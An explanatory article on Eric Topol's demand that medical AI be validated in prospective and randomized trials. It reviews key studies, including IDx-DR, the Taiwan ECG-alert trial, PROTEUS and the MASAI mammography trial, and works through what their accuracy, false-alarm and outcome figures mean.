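# Eric Topol's demand for prospective and randomized validation of medical AI

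## Topol's argument of 2018 and 2019 that accuracy on stored data is not proof

Eric Topol is a cardiologist and the executive vice president of Scripps Research, a nonprofit biomedical institute in California. Since 2018 he has argued that a medical AI system can score well on stored scans and records without helping patients. He wants hospitals to wait for studies on patients in ordinary care, and where possible for randomized trials, before adopting such a system. He is enthusiastic about AI, and in his book *Deep Medicine* (2019) he predicts that it will give doctors back their time with patients. Yet the passage he read aloud in The Nocturnists' *The Promise of AI in Medicine with Eric Topol, MD* (2023) describes the field as "very short on real-world clinical proof of effectiveness". In an interview, the European Medical Journal's *Eric Topol* (2026), he still called the well-validated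 uses, such as mammography and colonoscopy, exceptions.

Topol headed cardiology at the Cleveland Clinic for 14 years before he moved to San Diego and founded what is now the Scripps Research Translational Institute. In Stanford Medicine's *Eric Topol on the Future of Healthy Aging* (2026), he recalls Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004, three years after he and his colleagues published a warning about it. He says the experience led him to write for the public as well as for other doctors. According to Cameron's *Eric Topol* (2026), he has written four best-selling books and writes a weekly newsletter, *Ground Truths*.

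### How researchers test a medical AI system

In a retrospective study, researchers run the AI system on data collected earlier, usually for another purpose, such as a hospital's archive of chest X-rays. In a prospective study, they plan the test in advance and run the system on patients as they arrive for care. A randomized controlled trial is a prospective study in which chance decides which patients get care with the AI and which get care without it, so that researchers can attribute a later difference between the groups to the AI. Before the trial, they choose a primary endpoint, the one result by which they will judge it. This may be a patient outcome, such as death or loss of sight, but it is often a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for a patient outcome, such as polyps found instead of cancers prevented.

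Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. Most AI systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen sick person higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

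### The state of the evidence in 2018

In May 2018 Topol told a symposium that nobody had published prospective, peer-reviewed data on any AI tool for clinical decisions. By then the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized at least three such tools. Tuma (2018) quotes him in *Caution needed with artificial intelligence in medicine, experts warn*: "I do demand outcomes." Topol added that he did not need every study to be a randomized trial, and that he objected to retrospective studies done entirely on a computer.

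Those two statements are in tension. A prospective study without a comparison group can show how often a system is right, but showing that the system helped patients is very difficult, because nobody knows how they would have fared without it. Topol has never asked for randomization in every case, but a demand for evidence about outcomes strongly favors it.

The count moved quickly. Bloomberg's *The Promise and Perils of AI Medical Care* (2018), published that August, cited Topol's running tally of 14 peer-reviewed papers on software that reads medical images. One was prospective, a study of small polyps in colonoscopy. The FDA had meanwhile let 13 AI products onto the market, most of them without a published paper on their performance. In January 2019 Topol set out the whole case in a review article in the journal *Nature Medicine*. Its main table lists 27 papers comparing algorithms with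 doctors, and he marked 5 of them as prospective. His text mentions some others, so five is a minimum. (Topol, in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, has since counted 44 randomized trials for colonoscopy alone.)

### The steps of the argument

The review begins with how researchers clean and select stored data. They drop poor images and often include far more sick people than a clinic would see. Only evidence can show whether this makes an algorithm look better than it is, and by 2018 there were examples of flaws that a test on stored data could not expose.

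Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research described one at the May symposium. He had worked on a model that sorted pneumonia patients by their risk of death, so that hospitals could send the low-risk ones home. It was very accurate on its test data, but it rated people with asthma as low-risk. Asthma patients in the records had died less often because they sought care sooner and doctors moved them into intensive care faster. A hospital that acted on the model would have taken away the treatment that had kept them alive. The accuracy score did not reveal the problem, because the pattern was real in the data. Caruana learned of it only because a colleague noticed the same pattern in a simpler model whose rules a person could read.

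Bloomberg reported that John Zech, a doctor in California, and his colleagues had found that software for reading chest X-rays gave a lot of weight to lettering that showed whether the picture came from a portable machine. Hospitals use portable machines for sicker patients, so software can do well on stored X-rays by recognizing the equipment rather than the disease.

Topol's next point, that AUC does not measure clinical usefulness, follows from the definition of AUC. It averages performance over all thresholds, but a clinic uses only one. The AUC also stays the same whether one patient in three has the disease or one in a hundred, even though there are more false alarms per true case when the disease is rarer. Nor does it measure whether a doctor acts on the result or whether acting helps.

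From there he reached the review's central claim, that accuracy is not clinical efficacy. He called the gap between the two the "AI chasm", a phrase he had used with a different meaning a few months before, in a paper with Pearse Keane, an ophthalmologist at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. That paper, *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis* (Keane and Topol, 2018), defined the chasm as the gap between developing a sound algorithm and using it in the real world. Closing it involved work such as adapting the algorithm to other populations and cameras, and rewriting research code to the standard of a medical device. In the review, the chasm lies between measured accuracy and proof that patients are better off. This later sense is more demanding, because a company could complete all the engineering work and still not know whether its product helps anyone.

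Keane and Topol's best historical evidence comes from older software for reading mammograms. The FDA approved computer-aided detection in 1998, and by 2008 it was used for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. A large study in 2015 then concluded that it did not improve diagnostic accuracy and might cause doctors to miss cancers. This is a strong warning against adopting software before checking it, but a weaker illustration of the chasm, because the software did not improve accuracy in practice. Topol gave a closer example in his 2023 conversation with The Nocturnists. Ultrasound screening in South Korea found a great many thyroid cancers but, he said, never changed any outcomes.

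Topol also warned that a flawed algorithm can harm many more patients than a single doctor's mistake, because it repeats its error wherever it runs. His example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM product that recommended cancer treatments and that hospitals in many countries had adopted. In July 2018 the medical news site Stat reported that, according to internal IBM documents, the product sometimes gave "unsafe and incorrect" advice. Topol noted in his review that its training had relied on a small number of invented cases, and that it had recommended giving a patient with severe bleeding a drug that can cause haemorrhage. Watson is a clear case of adoption without proof. But hospitals did not buy it because of high measured accuracy, so it is weak evidence about whether a system with such accuracy would fail patients.

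A medical AI system makes more errors the more it is used, but it also helps more patients, so deciding what to do about the errors is a judgement about risk. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the eye examinations that guidelines recommend, and some of them will lose their sight if a good screening system is held back for three years. Topol gives more weight to the unknown harms of early use than to the harms of delay. A reader can share this preference, which is the usual one in medicine for drugs, without thinking that the evidence requires it.

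His conclusion, that AI deserves no exemption from medicine's usual rules of evidence, is likewise a judgement. It can also favour AI, because on this view a good trial can stand in for an explanation of how the AI works. Many people object to neural networks because nobody can explain how they reach their answers. Topol replied in *Deep Medicine*, and again in 2023, that doctors already use anaesthetics and electroconvulsive therapy without knowing how they work. He imagined a trial of 100,000 people in which half had the AI, half had a sham version, and the AI saved lives. He asked whether a doctor would refuse to use it until someone could explain it.

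Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, raised the most practical difficulty at the same 2018 symposium. The usual rules developed around drugs, which take years to create and then stay the same, whereas software changes constantly. A regulator who demanded a new evaluation after every change would halt development. Califf wanted a lighter check before sale and a study of clinical outcomes afterwards. His objection applies strongly to systems that keep learning in use, but less to those of 2018, whose makers froze the software before testing it, as Keane and Topol pointed out.

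Topol proposed a fixed order of steps. Developers would validate the algorithm on stored data and publish the result, then validate it in the clinic and publish again. A regulator would approve it only after both publications, and doctors would not use it until then. Publishing both results before approval is unusual, and it lets outside researchers check the evidence while it can still affect the decision. Topol left open whether the clinical step had to be a randomized trial.

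### The IDx trial

The 2018 study that came closest to Topol's scheme tested IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can cause blindness. IDx-DR was the first AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the image. But the FDA authorized it in April and the paper came out in August, the reverse of the order Topol called for.

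In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took pictures for the AI after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images of the same patients, and expert readers in Wisconsin graded those without seeing the AI's output. Both the AI and the readers produced usable results for 819 patients. The AI flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After the statistical adjustments in the protocol, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, against targets of 85% and 82.5%.

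Keane and Topol welcomed the trial but also criticized it. The confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. The analysis also excluded 40 patients who had no completed expert grading. If the AI had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the target but above the 75% that the trial was designed to rule out. IDx, which makes the system, funded the study.

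They also compared these results with retrospective studies of retinal images, in which AUCs had reached 0.99 in two datasets, and remarked that testing on stored data was never likely to match assessment in the clinic. The comparison is loose, because the algorithms were different and AUC and sensitivity are different measures. Abràmoff and colleagues provide a better one. An almost identical version of their system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the clinics. They attribute the drop partly to less selected patients and less experienced photographers, which is Topol's point, but also to a stricter reference standard, since the Wisconsin experts used images that showed more than twice as much of the retina as the AI's images did. Sensitivity on the stored data would also have been somewhat lower if the earlier test had used the better images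 as its reference.

The trial was careful, but it measured only accuracy. It had no comparison group, and nobody followed the patients to see whether they kept their sight. Keane and Topol said so directly, and added that randomized trials "may not be feasible or warranted in every case".

### False alarms among 1,000 patients

What a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% mean for a clinic depends on how many of its patients are sick. If *p* is the share with the disease, the share of alarms that are correct (the positive predictive value) is

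0.872*p* / (0.872*p* + 0.093(1 − *p*)),

where 0.093 is the share of healthy people whom the system wrongly flags. Suppose that 1,000 patients come for screening and that 10% of them, or 100, have the disease. The system catches 87 and misses 13. Of the 900 healthy patients it flags 84, so about half of all alarms are false. At 1% there are only 10 sick patients, of whom it catches about 9, but now 990 are healthy and it flags 92 of them. Ten alarms in eleven are false.

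| Share with disease | Sick patients flagged | Sick patients missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% (about as in the IDx trial) | 209 | 31 | 71 | 75% |
| 10% | 87 | 13 | 84 | 51% |
| 1% | 9 | 1 | 92 | 9% |

The accuracy figures are the same in every row. In reality they would probably shift a little, because populations with less disease tend to have milder cases, which are harder to see.

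The figures in the top row look favourable because, partway through the trial, the investigators began to seek out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, as they were not finding enough disease to measure sensitivity. This extra selection had less effect than one might guess, since 97 (19%) of the 500 analysable patients who came in without it had the disease.

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reports a six-month test of a grading system at a single practice in Western Australia. It is one of the five studies that Topol marked as prospective. Of 193 patients, two had disease that called for a specialist. The system flagged both, along with 15 people who did not need referral, some of them because of reflections from a dirty lens. Only 12% of its alarms were correct, because disease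 was rare in this practice. About one patient in a hundred had it, compared with roughly one case in three in the image collections that researchers had used for earlier tests. The system's specificity was 92%, almost the same as the 93% it had shown on stored images. Two sick patients are too few to give a useful estimate of sensitivity, but the study is strong evidence about false alarms.

False alarms perhaps don't matter very much for this disease. An eye specialist sees every flagged patient before any treatment, and guidelines already advise a yearly eye examination for people with diabetes, so a false alarm mostly sends someone to an appointment that was due anyway. Kanagasingam and colleagues still wanted an ophthalmologist to check flagged images before referral, which would make the system less independent. The same 92 false alarms would be far more serious for a cancer scan that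 leads to a biopsy, but accuracy figures don't measure that difference.

IDx-DR has since spread to more than 1,000 clinics, according to a manufacturer's figure repeated in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that a later randomized trial, ACCESS, found that autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%. Testing on stored images could not have shown this benefit, though completed screening is still a surrogate for sight.

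## The first randomized trials and what they measured, 2020 to 2024

By September 2020, the randomized trials Topol had asked for were starting to appear. Topol (2020), in *Welcoming new guidelines for AI clinical research*, counted seven completed trials in real clinical settings. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, reviewed the seven and found their scope narrow. Five tested AI assistance with endoscopy, six took place in just four Chinese hospitals, and most had many patients but only four to eight clinicians.

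One of the seven trials supported Topol's warning. In a retrospective study, an AI system for diagnosing childhood cataracts had seemed to outperform doctors, but in the randomized trial it was less accurate than senior consultants. A single case can't show how common such reversals are, but nobody would have known about this one without the trial.

### What SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI ask for

Topol wrote his commentary to welcome two guidelines that several journals published that month. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, or plan, that researchers write before a trial, and CONSORT-AI covers the report they publish afterwards. Both extend existing checklists for trials of any treatment. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) describe in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* how 31 experts voted on each proposed item and kept those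 that at least 80% supported.

The CONSORT-AI guideline has 14 reporting items specific to trials of AI. Researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used, how they obtained its input data, how much skill its users needed and how its output was used in decisions. They should also report any analysis of the AI's errors, or justify not doing one, and say whether outsiders can access the system.

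Another item covers what happened to poor or missing inputs. Genin and Grote write that Google tried its diabetic eye-screening system in 11 clinics in Thailand, where it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as too poor to read. The clinics asked those patients to come back another day. A report that left out these patients would describe only the easier cases.

The guidelines cover what researchers disclose but let them choose what to measure, so a trial that counts polyps at one hospital can satisfy every item. Adoption was also slow. Harvard AIM's *AI in randomized clinical trials* describes a review of 41 trials, none of which met all the CONSORT-AI items, though many probably began before the guidelines existed.

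### The 86 trials that Han and colleagues reviewed

In *AI in health and medicine* (2022), Rajpurkar, Chen, Topol and colleagues credited prospective studies with helping to narrow the gap between research and deployment. Such studies can measure effects that are missing from stored data because they depend on what people do with the AI's output. One trial measured how long patients with diabetes stayed within their target blood glucose range when an AI helped to set their insulin doses. Another measured whether people went to an eye specialist more often if they got an AI's result immediately.

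Both examples come from the fullest survey of the period, *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024), which Topol co-led as joint senior author. The team searched three publication databases and an international trial registry for work from January 2018 to mid-November 2023. To qualify, a trial had to test a non-linear model, such as a neural network, rather than a simple risk score. The model also had to influence how a clinical team managed real patients, and the results had to be in a full, peer-reviewed article in English. The search returned about 10,500 records, and 86 trials qualified.

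Seventy of the 86 trials (81%) had a favourable result on the primary endpoint. In 65, the AI group did significantly better. The other five were non-inferiority trials, which aim only to show that care with the AI is not worse than the alternative by more than a preset margin. Fifteen trials found no significant effect, and the AI did significantly worse in one, the cataract trial.

| Type of primary endpoint | Trials | Favourable | Example |
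|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield or performance | 46 | 35 (76%) | Polyps found |
| Care management | 18 | 17 (94%) | Time within target blood glucose |
| Patient behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 12 (80%) | Following up a referral |
| Clinical decision making | 7 | 6 (86%) | Talks with cancer patients about serious illness |
| All | 86 | 70 (81%) | |

More than half the trials tested whether doctors found more, or measured better, with the AI. These trials provide stronger evidence than tests on stored scans because the doctors were treating real patients. But their endpoints are surrogates for patient outcomes, so most of the AI chasm remains.

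The 81% success rate probably overstates how often medical AI helps, for several reasons. The most important, which Han and colleagues stress themselves, is that researchers and companies are more likely to publish a success than a failure. Han and colleagues cite a review that found 627 registered trials of AI technology but could readily identify only nine as published. Those numbers overstate the problem, because many of the trials were unfinished and Han and colleagues found 86 published ones by searching harder. But nobody knows how many of the missing trials failed, and 30 unpublished failures would be enough to lower the success rate to 60%.

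The trials were also small, with a median of 359 patients, and 54 of the 86 (63%) ran at a single centre. A small trial reaches statistical significance only when the measured effect is large, so small trials with significant results tend to overestimate the effect. Thirty-seven of the trials were in gastroenterology, and Wuhan University and the companies Wision AI, Medtronic and Fujifilm ran 24 of those. Companies developed the models tested in 47 of the 86 trials. Only 22 trials reported race or ethnicity, which makes it harder for other hospitals to judge whether their patients resemble those in the trials. Of the 63 trials from 2021 onwards, 12 cited CONSORT-AI.

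The success rate also does not account for doctors' time. The work went faster with the AI in 18 of the 52 trials that measured time and slower in 13. Twelve of those 13 were in gastroenterology, while the work went faster in all five radiology trials that measured time.

Reviews from 2026 do not give a single running total of trials because their inclusion rules differ. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) searched up to January 2026 and included 54 randomized trials, of which 40 (74%) were positive. Only six of the 54 tested polyp detection in colonoscopy, although Topol counts 44 such trials, so the review doesn't cover the whole field. Chatbots and adaptive apps made up 22 of the 54 and had the most consistent benefits. However, 12 of the trials compared the AI with no treatment or a waiting list, which makes a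 benefit easier to show.

The quality of the trials has not obviously improved. In *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, Zah, Grbic and colleagues (2026) examined 84 trials of AI-based digital health tools. Of these trials, 18% had no comparison group, and only 6% were double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor staff knew who was getting the AI. In 39%, the researchers had not calculated beforehand how many patients they needed.

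### The Taiwan trial

None of the trials in the 2024 review had death as its primary endpoint, as Topol pointed out in his newsletter that April. A trial with that endpoint came out the same day. In that trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a deep-learning system that reads an electrocardiogram, the tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates the patient's risk of dying.

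The researchers enrolled 15,965 patients under the care of 39 doctors at two hospitals in Taiwan and randomly decided, for each patient, whether the doctor would get the AI's report. If the patient's risk score was higher than that of 95% of people in earlier data, the doctor also got a warning. The researchers identified the high-risk patients in the control group too, so they could compare them with the high-risk patients whose doctors got a warning. Chin Lin, the lead researcher, said the team asked doctors to take the alerts seriously but let them choose the treatment (Merschel, 2023, *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*).

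The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death in the two groups over the 90 days, was 0.83 for all patients and 0.69 for those at high risk, which are reductions of 17% and 31%. The absolute differences are more useful to a hospital. *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, the team's conference abstract (Lin, Lin and Liu), gives the number of high-risk patients used in the table below. The number of patients per death averted is 1 divided by the absolute difference, so for all patients it is 1/0.007, or 143. The ranges are approximate because they rest on rounded percentages.

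| | Died within 90 days, usual care | Died within 90 days, AI alerts | Absolute difference | Patients per death averted | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15,965 patients | 4.3% | 3.6% | 0.7 points | 143 | 80 to over 1,000 |
| 1,397 high-risk patients | 23.0% | 16.0% | 7.0 points | 14 | 9 to 35 |

Both rows describe mostly the same deaths. If the AI group had died at the control group's rate, it would have had about 56 more deaths, roughly 50 of them among its 709 high-risk patients. The overall result is fragile because the confidence interval for the hazard ratio, 0.70 to 0.99, almost reaches 1, which would mean no effect. The high-risk result is firmer, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.90, and the researchers had planned that analysis in advance.

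Topol called the trial a major milestone. He considered saving 7 lives per 100 high-risk patients as good as or better than what medicine's most effective treatments achieve, such as statins for people who already have heart disease. The comparison somewhat favors the alert, because nearly a quarter of the high-risk patients in the control group died within three months, and a large absolute reduction is easier to achieve when so many people are dying.

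He said the main limitation was that the mechanism is unknown. The high-risk patients in the AI group got more intensive care, more treatment for abnormal heart rhythms and more tests, but it isn't clear which of these saved lives. Deaths from heart causes fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which accounts for only about a third of the 7-point difference. The rest came from noncardiac deaths, which is odd for a heart test unless the alert mainly made doctors look again at very sick people.

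Rohan Khera, a cardiologist at Yale who took no part in the study, also told Merschel that patients tend to do better when doctors watch them closely and test them more. That is consistent with the finding that alerts reduced deaths, but hospitals may not need this AI to get the benefit. The AI's score rose with age, heart rate and a standard bedside warning score. A trial with a third group, whose doctors got alerts based on the bedside score alone, could settle whether the AI is needed.

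Topol has long said that he would accept an AI that nobody can explain if a good trial showed that it saved lives. But it is still unclear which changes in care saved lives in Taiwan, and the answer affects whether other hospitals would see the same result. The same alerts might not save lives at a hospital with no free intensive care beds.

Nobody seems to have repeated the result yet. A review from August 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, includes no other randomized trial with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a randomized trial of a system that screens hospital patients for weak pumping of the heart. Within 30 days, 4.3% of patients died with the AI and 4.5% without it, a difference that chance could easily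 explain. Doctors ordered heart ultrasounds equally often in both groups, so the AI apparently did not change what they did.

Several of the Taiwanese researchers may profit from sales of their system outside the country's military hospitals, 14 of which already use it. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, a cost analysis estimated that the alerts cost $59,500 per death averted, with an interval from a small saving to almost $386,000.

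### The sepsis model and the PROTEUS trial

Other systems performed much worse in use. Han and colleagues cite a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who tested it on hospital patients in 2021 found that it performed "substantially worse" than its developer had reported, and that its wrong or irrelevant alerts were wearing staff out. Hospitals had adopted it before anyone published such a test, the reverse of the order Topol proposed in 2019. The researchers found the problem without a randomized trial, through external validation, which means testing a model on data from places that supplied none of its training data. The case is strong evidence for checking a system locally before switching it on, but little evidence for or against randomized trials.

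PROTEUS was a large randomized trial that produced no clear answer. It tested software that helps doctors read stress echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart at rest and under strain) and decide who needs an angiogram, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. According to the European Society of Cardiology (2024), 20 British hospitals randomized 2,341 patients. A referral counted as correct if the angiogram revealed severe disease, and a decision not to refer counted as a miss if the patient had a heart attack or died of heart disease within six months.

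With the AI, doctors correctly referred 34 of the 53 patients who needed an angiogram (64%). Without it, they correctly referred 27 of 49 (55%). The AUC was 0.63 with the AI and 0.55 without. The trial was designed to show that the AI group's AUC was at most 0.05 lower, but it failed to show non-inferiority because the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.22 lower to 0.39 higher. The data are compatible with both considerable harm and considerable benefit, so they don't establish that the software makes no difference.

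The result depended entirely on 102 patients who had severe disease or a later event. Ultromics, the company behind the software, blames the low number of angiograms. It had expected doctors to refer about 15% of patients and says they referred about 8%, though 85 referrals among 2,341 patients is under 4%. It thinks one possible cause is that other trials had meanwhile shown that drugs work about as well as invasive treatment.

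Ross Upton, the lead author, who helped to develop the software, stressed that less experienced doctors seemed to benefit. That is a good reason to run another trial, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a subgroup and PROTEUS missed its primary endpoint. The trial also shows how much work Topol's standard can require, since two years at 20 hospitals did not settle the question.

### Objections to randomized trials, and other designs

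Genin and Grote agree with Topol that randomized trials of medical AI are necessary. But they object that randomization makes the patient groups comparable only at the start, and that AI introduces new sources of bias afterwards.

A trial's result can depend partly on which doctors use the AI. Genin and Grote cite a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which less experienced clinicians gained a lot from an AI's advice, while experienced ones gained little and did worse when they let it overrule a diagnosis they had been confident about. If a trial has three senior and three junior doctors and assigns three of the six at random to work with the AI, there is a one in ten chance that all the seniors end up in the same group. Genin and Grote would instead randomize each doctor's patients, so that every doctor works both with and without the AI. The Taiwan trial, which randomized by patient, came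 close to this.

Doctors may also behave differently because they know they are competing with a machine or relying on one. In one colonoscopy trial, the researchers tried to hide which system was real by giving the control group a sham AI that put alert boxes around bubbles and faeces. Genin and Grote object that this compared the AI with a deliberate distraction and so probably exaggerated its value. They suggest having a human expert in another room produce the control group's alerts, and adding a third group of patients whose doctors get no alerts. They also want trials to last more than a few weeks, because doctors may be unusually attentive when a system is new to them, and may later ignore it or rely on it too much.

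These criticisms make Topol's demand harder to meet. A trial would need more doctors and more time, and it would have to measure how the AI changed care and show which changes helped patients. The Taiwan trial recorded the changes in care but could not show which of them reduced deaths. The criticisms don't favor retrospective studies, which provide even less evidence about how doctors react to an AI.

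Han and colleagues concede that a paired design may be the best way to measure the accuracy of AI that reads still images. In this design, doctors read the same scans with and without the AI, so differences between patients cannot distort the comparison. The IDx trial of 2018 was also paired, since the AI and the expert readers judged the same people.

Paired studies, in which radiologists read the same scans with and without AI, can need far fewer patients than trials with two separate groups. If an AI raises the share of cancers that radiologists find from 80% to 85%, a trial with separate groups needs about 900 people with cancer in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gain. A paired study needs about 280 people with cancer in total if the two readings disagree on 9% of the cancers. The method does not work for colonoscopy, because doctors usually remove the polyps they find,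 so nobody can look for them a second time. It also can't measure patient outcomes, since each patient is treated only once. Paired studies can therefore meet Topol's demand for prospective proof of accuracy, but not his demand for proof that patients benefit.

To study outcomes, researchers can use a cluster design, which randomizes whole clinics so that a doctor does not have to use the AI for some patients and not for others. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes one such trial, EAGLE, which tested an AI that checks routine electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heart. The trial included 22,641 patients at 45 Mayo Clinic practices, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*.

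The same review shows how easily researchers can lose the protection of randomization when they analyse the results. In an English trial of screening for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, doctors diagnosed a rhythm disorder in 5.63% of high-risk people in the AI group and 4.93% in the control group, a difference that chance could explain. The figure was 9.41% among those who came for the test, but this higher rate may not be due to screening alone, because these people had chosen to come and may have differed from the control group in other ways.

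A stepped-wedge trial suits a hospital that has already decided to adopt a system, because every clinic eventually gets the AI, in a random order. Han and colleagues include two such trials. In one, oncologists who received an AI's predictions of which patients were likely to die had more conversations with patients about serious illness. In the other, an AI identified people with atrial fibrillation at high risk of stroke, but this did not lead doctors to start more of them on blood thinners. But more clinics have the AI later in a stepped-wedge trial than earlier, so researchers have to separate its effect from anything else that changed over the same months.

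## Imaging AI in 2025 and 2026, tested in trials but little used

By 2026 Topol was complaining that doctors were ignoring good evidence for imaging AI, meaning systems that read scans, endoscopy video and other medical pictures. In 2018 his complaint had been that medical AI was reaching patients without evidence. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Topol (2026) calls better reading of medical images AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, and says that randomized trials have validated it. He wants to bridge the "gaping chasm between research and practice", which is close to the AI chasm as he and Keane defined it in 2018. His 2019 version was stricter and called for proof that patients are better off.

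Topol is blunter in his newsletter, where he asked in February 2026, in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I.*, "If not now, then when?" *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, published by 5 May 2026, extends the complaint to AI for colonoscopy, retinal photographs and CT scans, and contrasts how little these tools are used with the rapid uptake of language models. Topol wants doctors to use AI more where it is proven and to run trials where it is not. He proposed the same rule in 2019, so he has not contradicted himself, provided that the tools he calls proven have passed the tests he used to ask for, and some have come much closer to passing than others.

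### The Swedish mammography trial

His best case is mammography, where the main evidence is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomized trial within Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women at four sites to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the usual practice in much of Europe. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read it, or two if it scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on the riskier images the AI also marked suspicious spots.

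*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. In the table, false alarms are recalls minus cancers found, and interval cancer counts are calculated from the published rates.

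| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| of which invasive | 270 | 217 |
| of which in situ (still confined to where they began) | 68 | 45 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
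| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with the AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. It led to 83 more recalls, but additional cancers account for 76 of those. These results are impressive, and could not have been obtained by testing the AI on stored mammograms.

The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which is a better measure of how patients fare than the number of cancers found, since an interval cancer is one that screening failed to catch. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, or 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to show only that the rate with AI would not be more than 20% higher, and they succeeded by a small margin. So MASAI is good evidence that AI can replace most second readings without letting many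 more cancers through, though it does not establish that fewer get through.

Topol reports the 12% difference as a reduction, along with 16% fewer invasive interval cancers and 27% fewer of the more aggressive types, and concludes that the AI "served a preventative role". Gommers and colleagues report the figures for these types only descriptively. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also calls the 12% difference nonsignificant, though it is enthusiastic about the trial as a whole.

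Topol's essay is addressed largely to Americans, but MASAI did not test the change an American clinic would usually make. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a clinic there would go from one reader to one reader with AI. The gain in cancers found could be larger than in Sweden, because there is no second radiologist to catch what the first one missed, while the saving in work could be smaller. Topol acknowledges the difference and cites an American study in which radiologists found cancer at a 21.6% higher rate among about 209,000 women with AI support than among about 371,000 without it. He also cites *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of more than 460,000 women, in which the rate was 17.6% higher with AI. Both are large studies of ordinary care, but neither was randomized,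 and neither tested Transpara, the product used in MASAI. Transpara has also changed substantially since the trial.

Randomized trials of Transpara are under way in Norway, with 140,000 women, and in the United States, with 400,000. Topol writes that one could argue such trials are no longer needed, and that a control group without AI might be unethical. That is arguable for Sweden but seems premature for the United States, since the American trial is the one that could show whether Transpara works there.

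### Overdiagnosis

Critics of screening worry about false alarms and about overdiagnosis, where screening finds a real cancer that would never have made the woman ill, so treatment can only harm her. False alarms were almost equally common in MASAI's two groups, which is reassuring, but the trial did not resolve the question of overdiagnosis.

Counting both the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers, the AI group had 420 and the control group had 355. Screening with the AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers, which leaves a surplus of 65. The groups were almost the same size, and randomization should have given them about the same number of cancers at the start, so the totals would be about equal if the AI had only brought forward diagnoses that would have happened within two years. Chance may explain part of the surplus. The rest are either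 cancers that would have surfaced later, in which case early detection may have helped, or cancers that would never have surfaced. Later screening rounds can help separate these, because if the AI mostly found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in that group next time.

The European panel takes the extra cancers as a sign of "genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis", because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This reasoning is weak, since harmless cancers also tend to be small and not to spread. A better reason for optimism is that about half of the 23 extra in situ cancers, the type that raises the most concern about overdiagnosis, were high-grade, and the number of lowest-grade ones did not increase.

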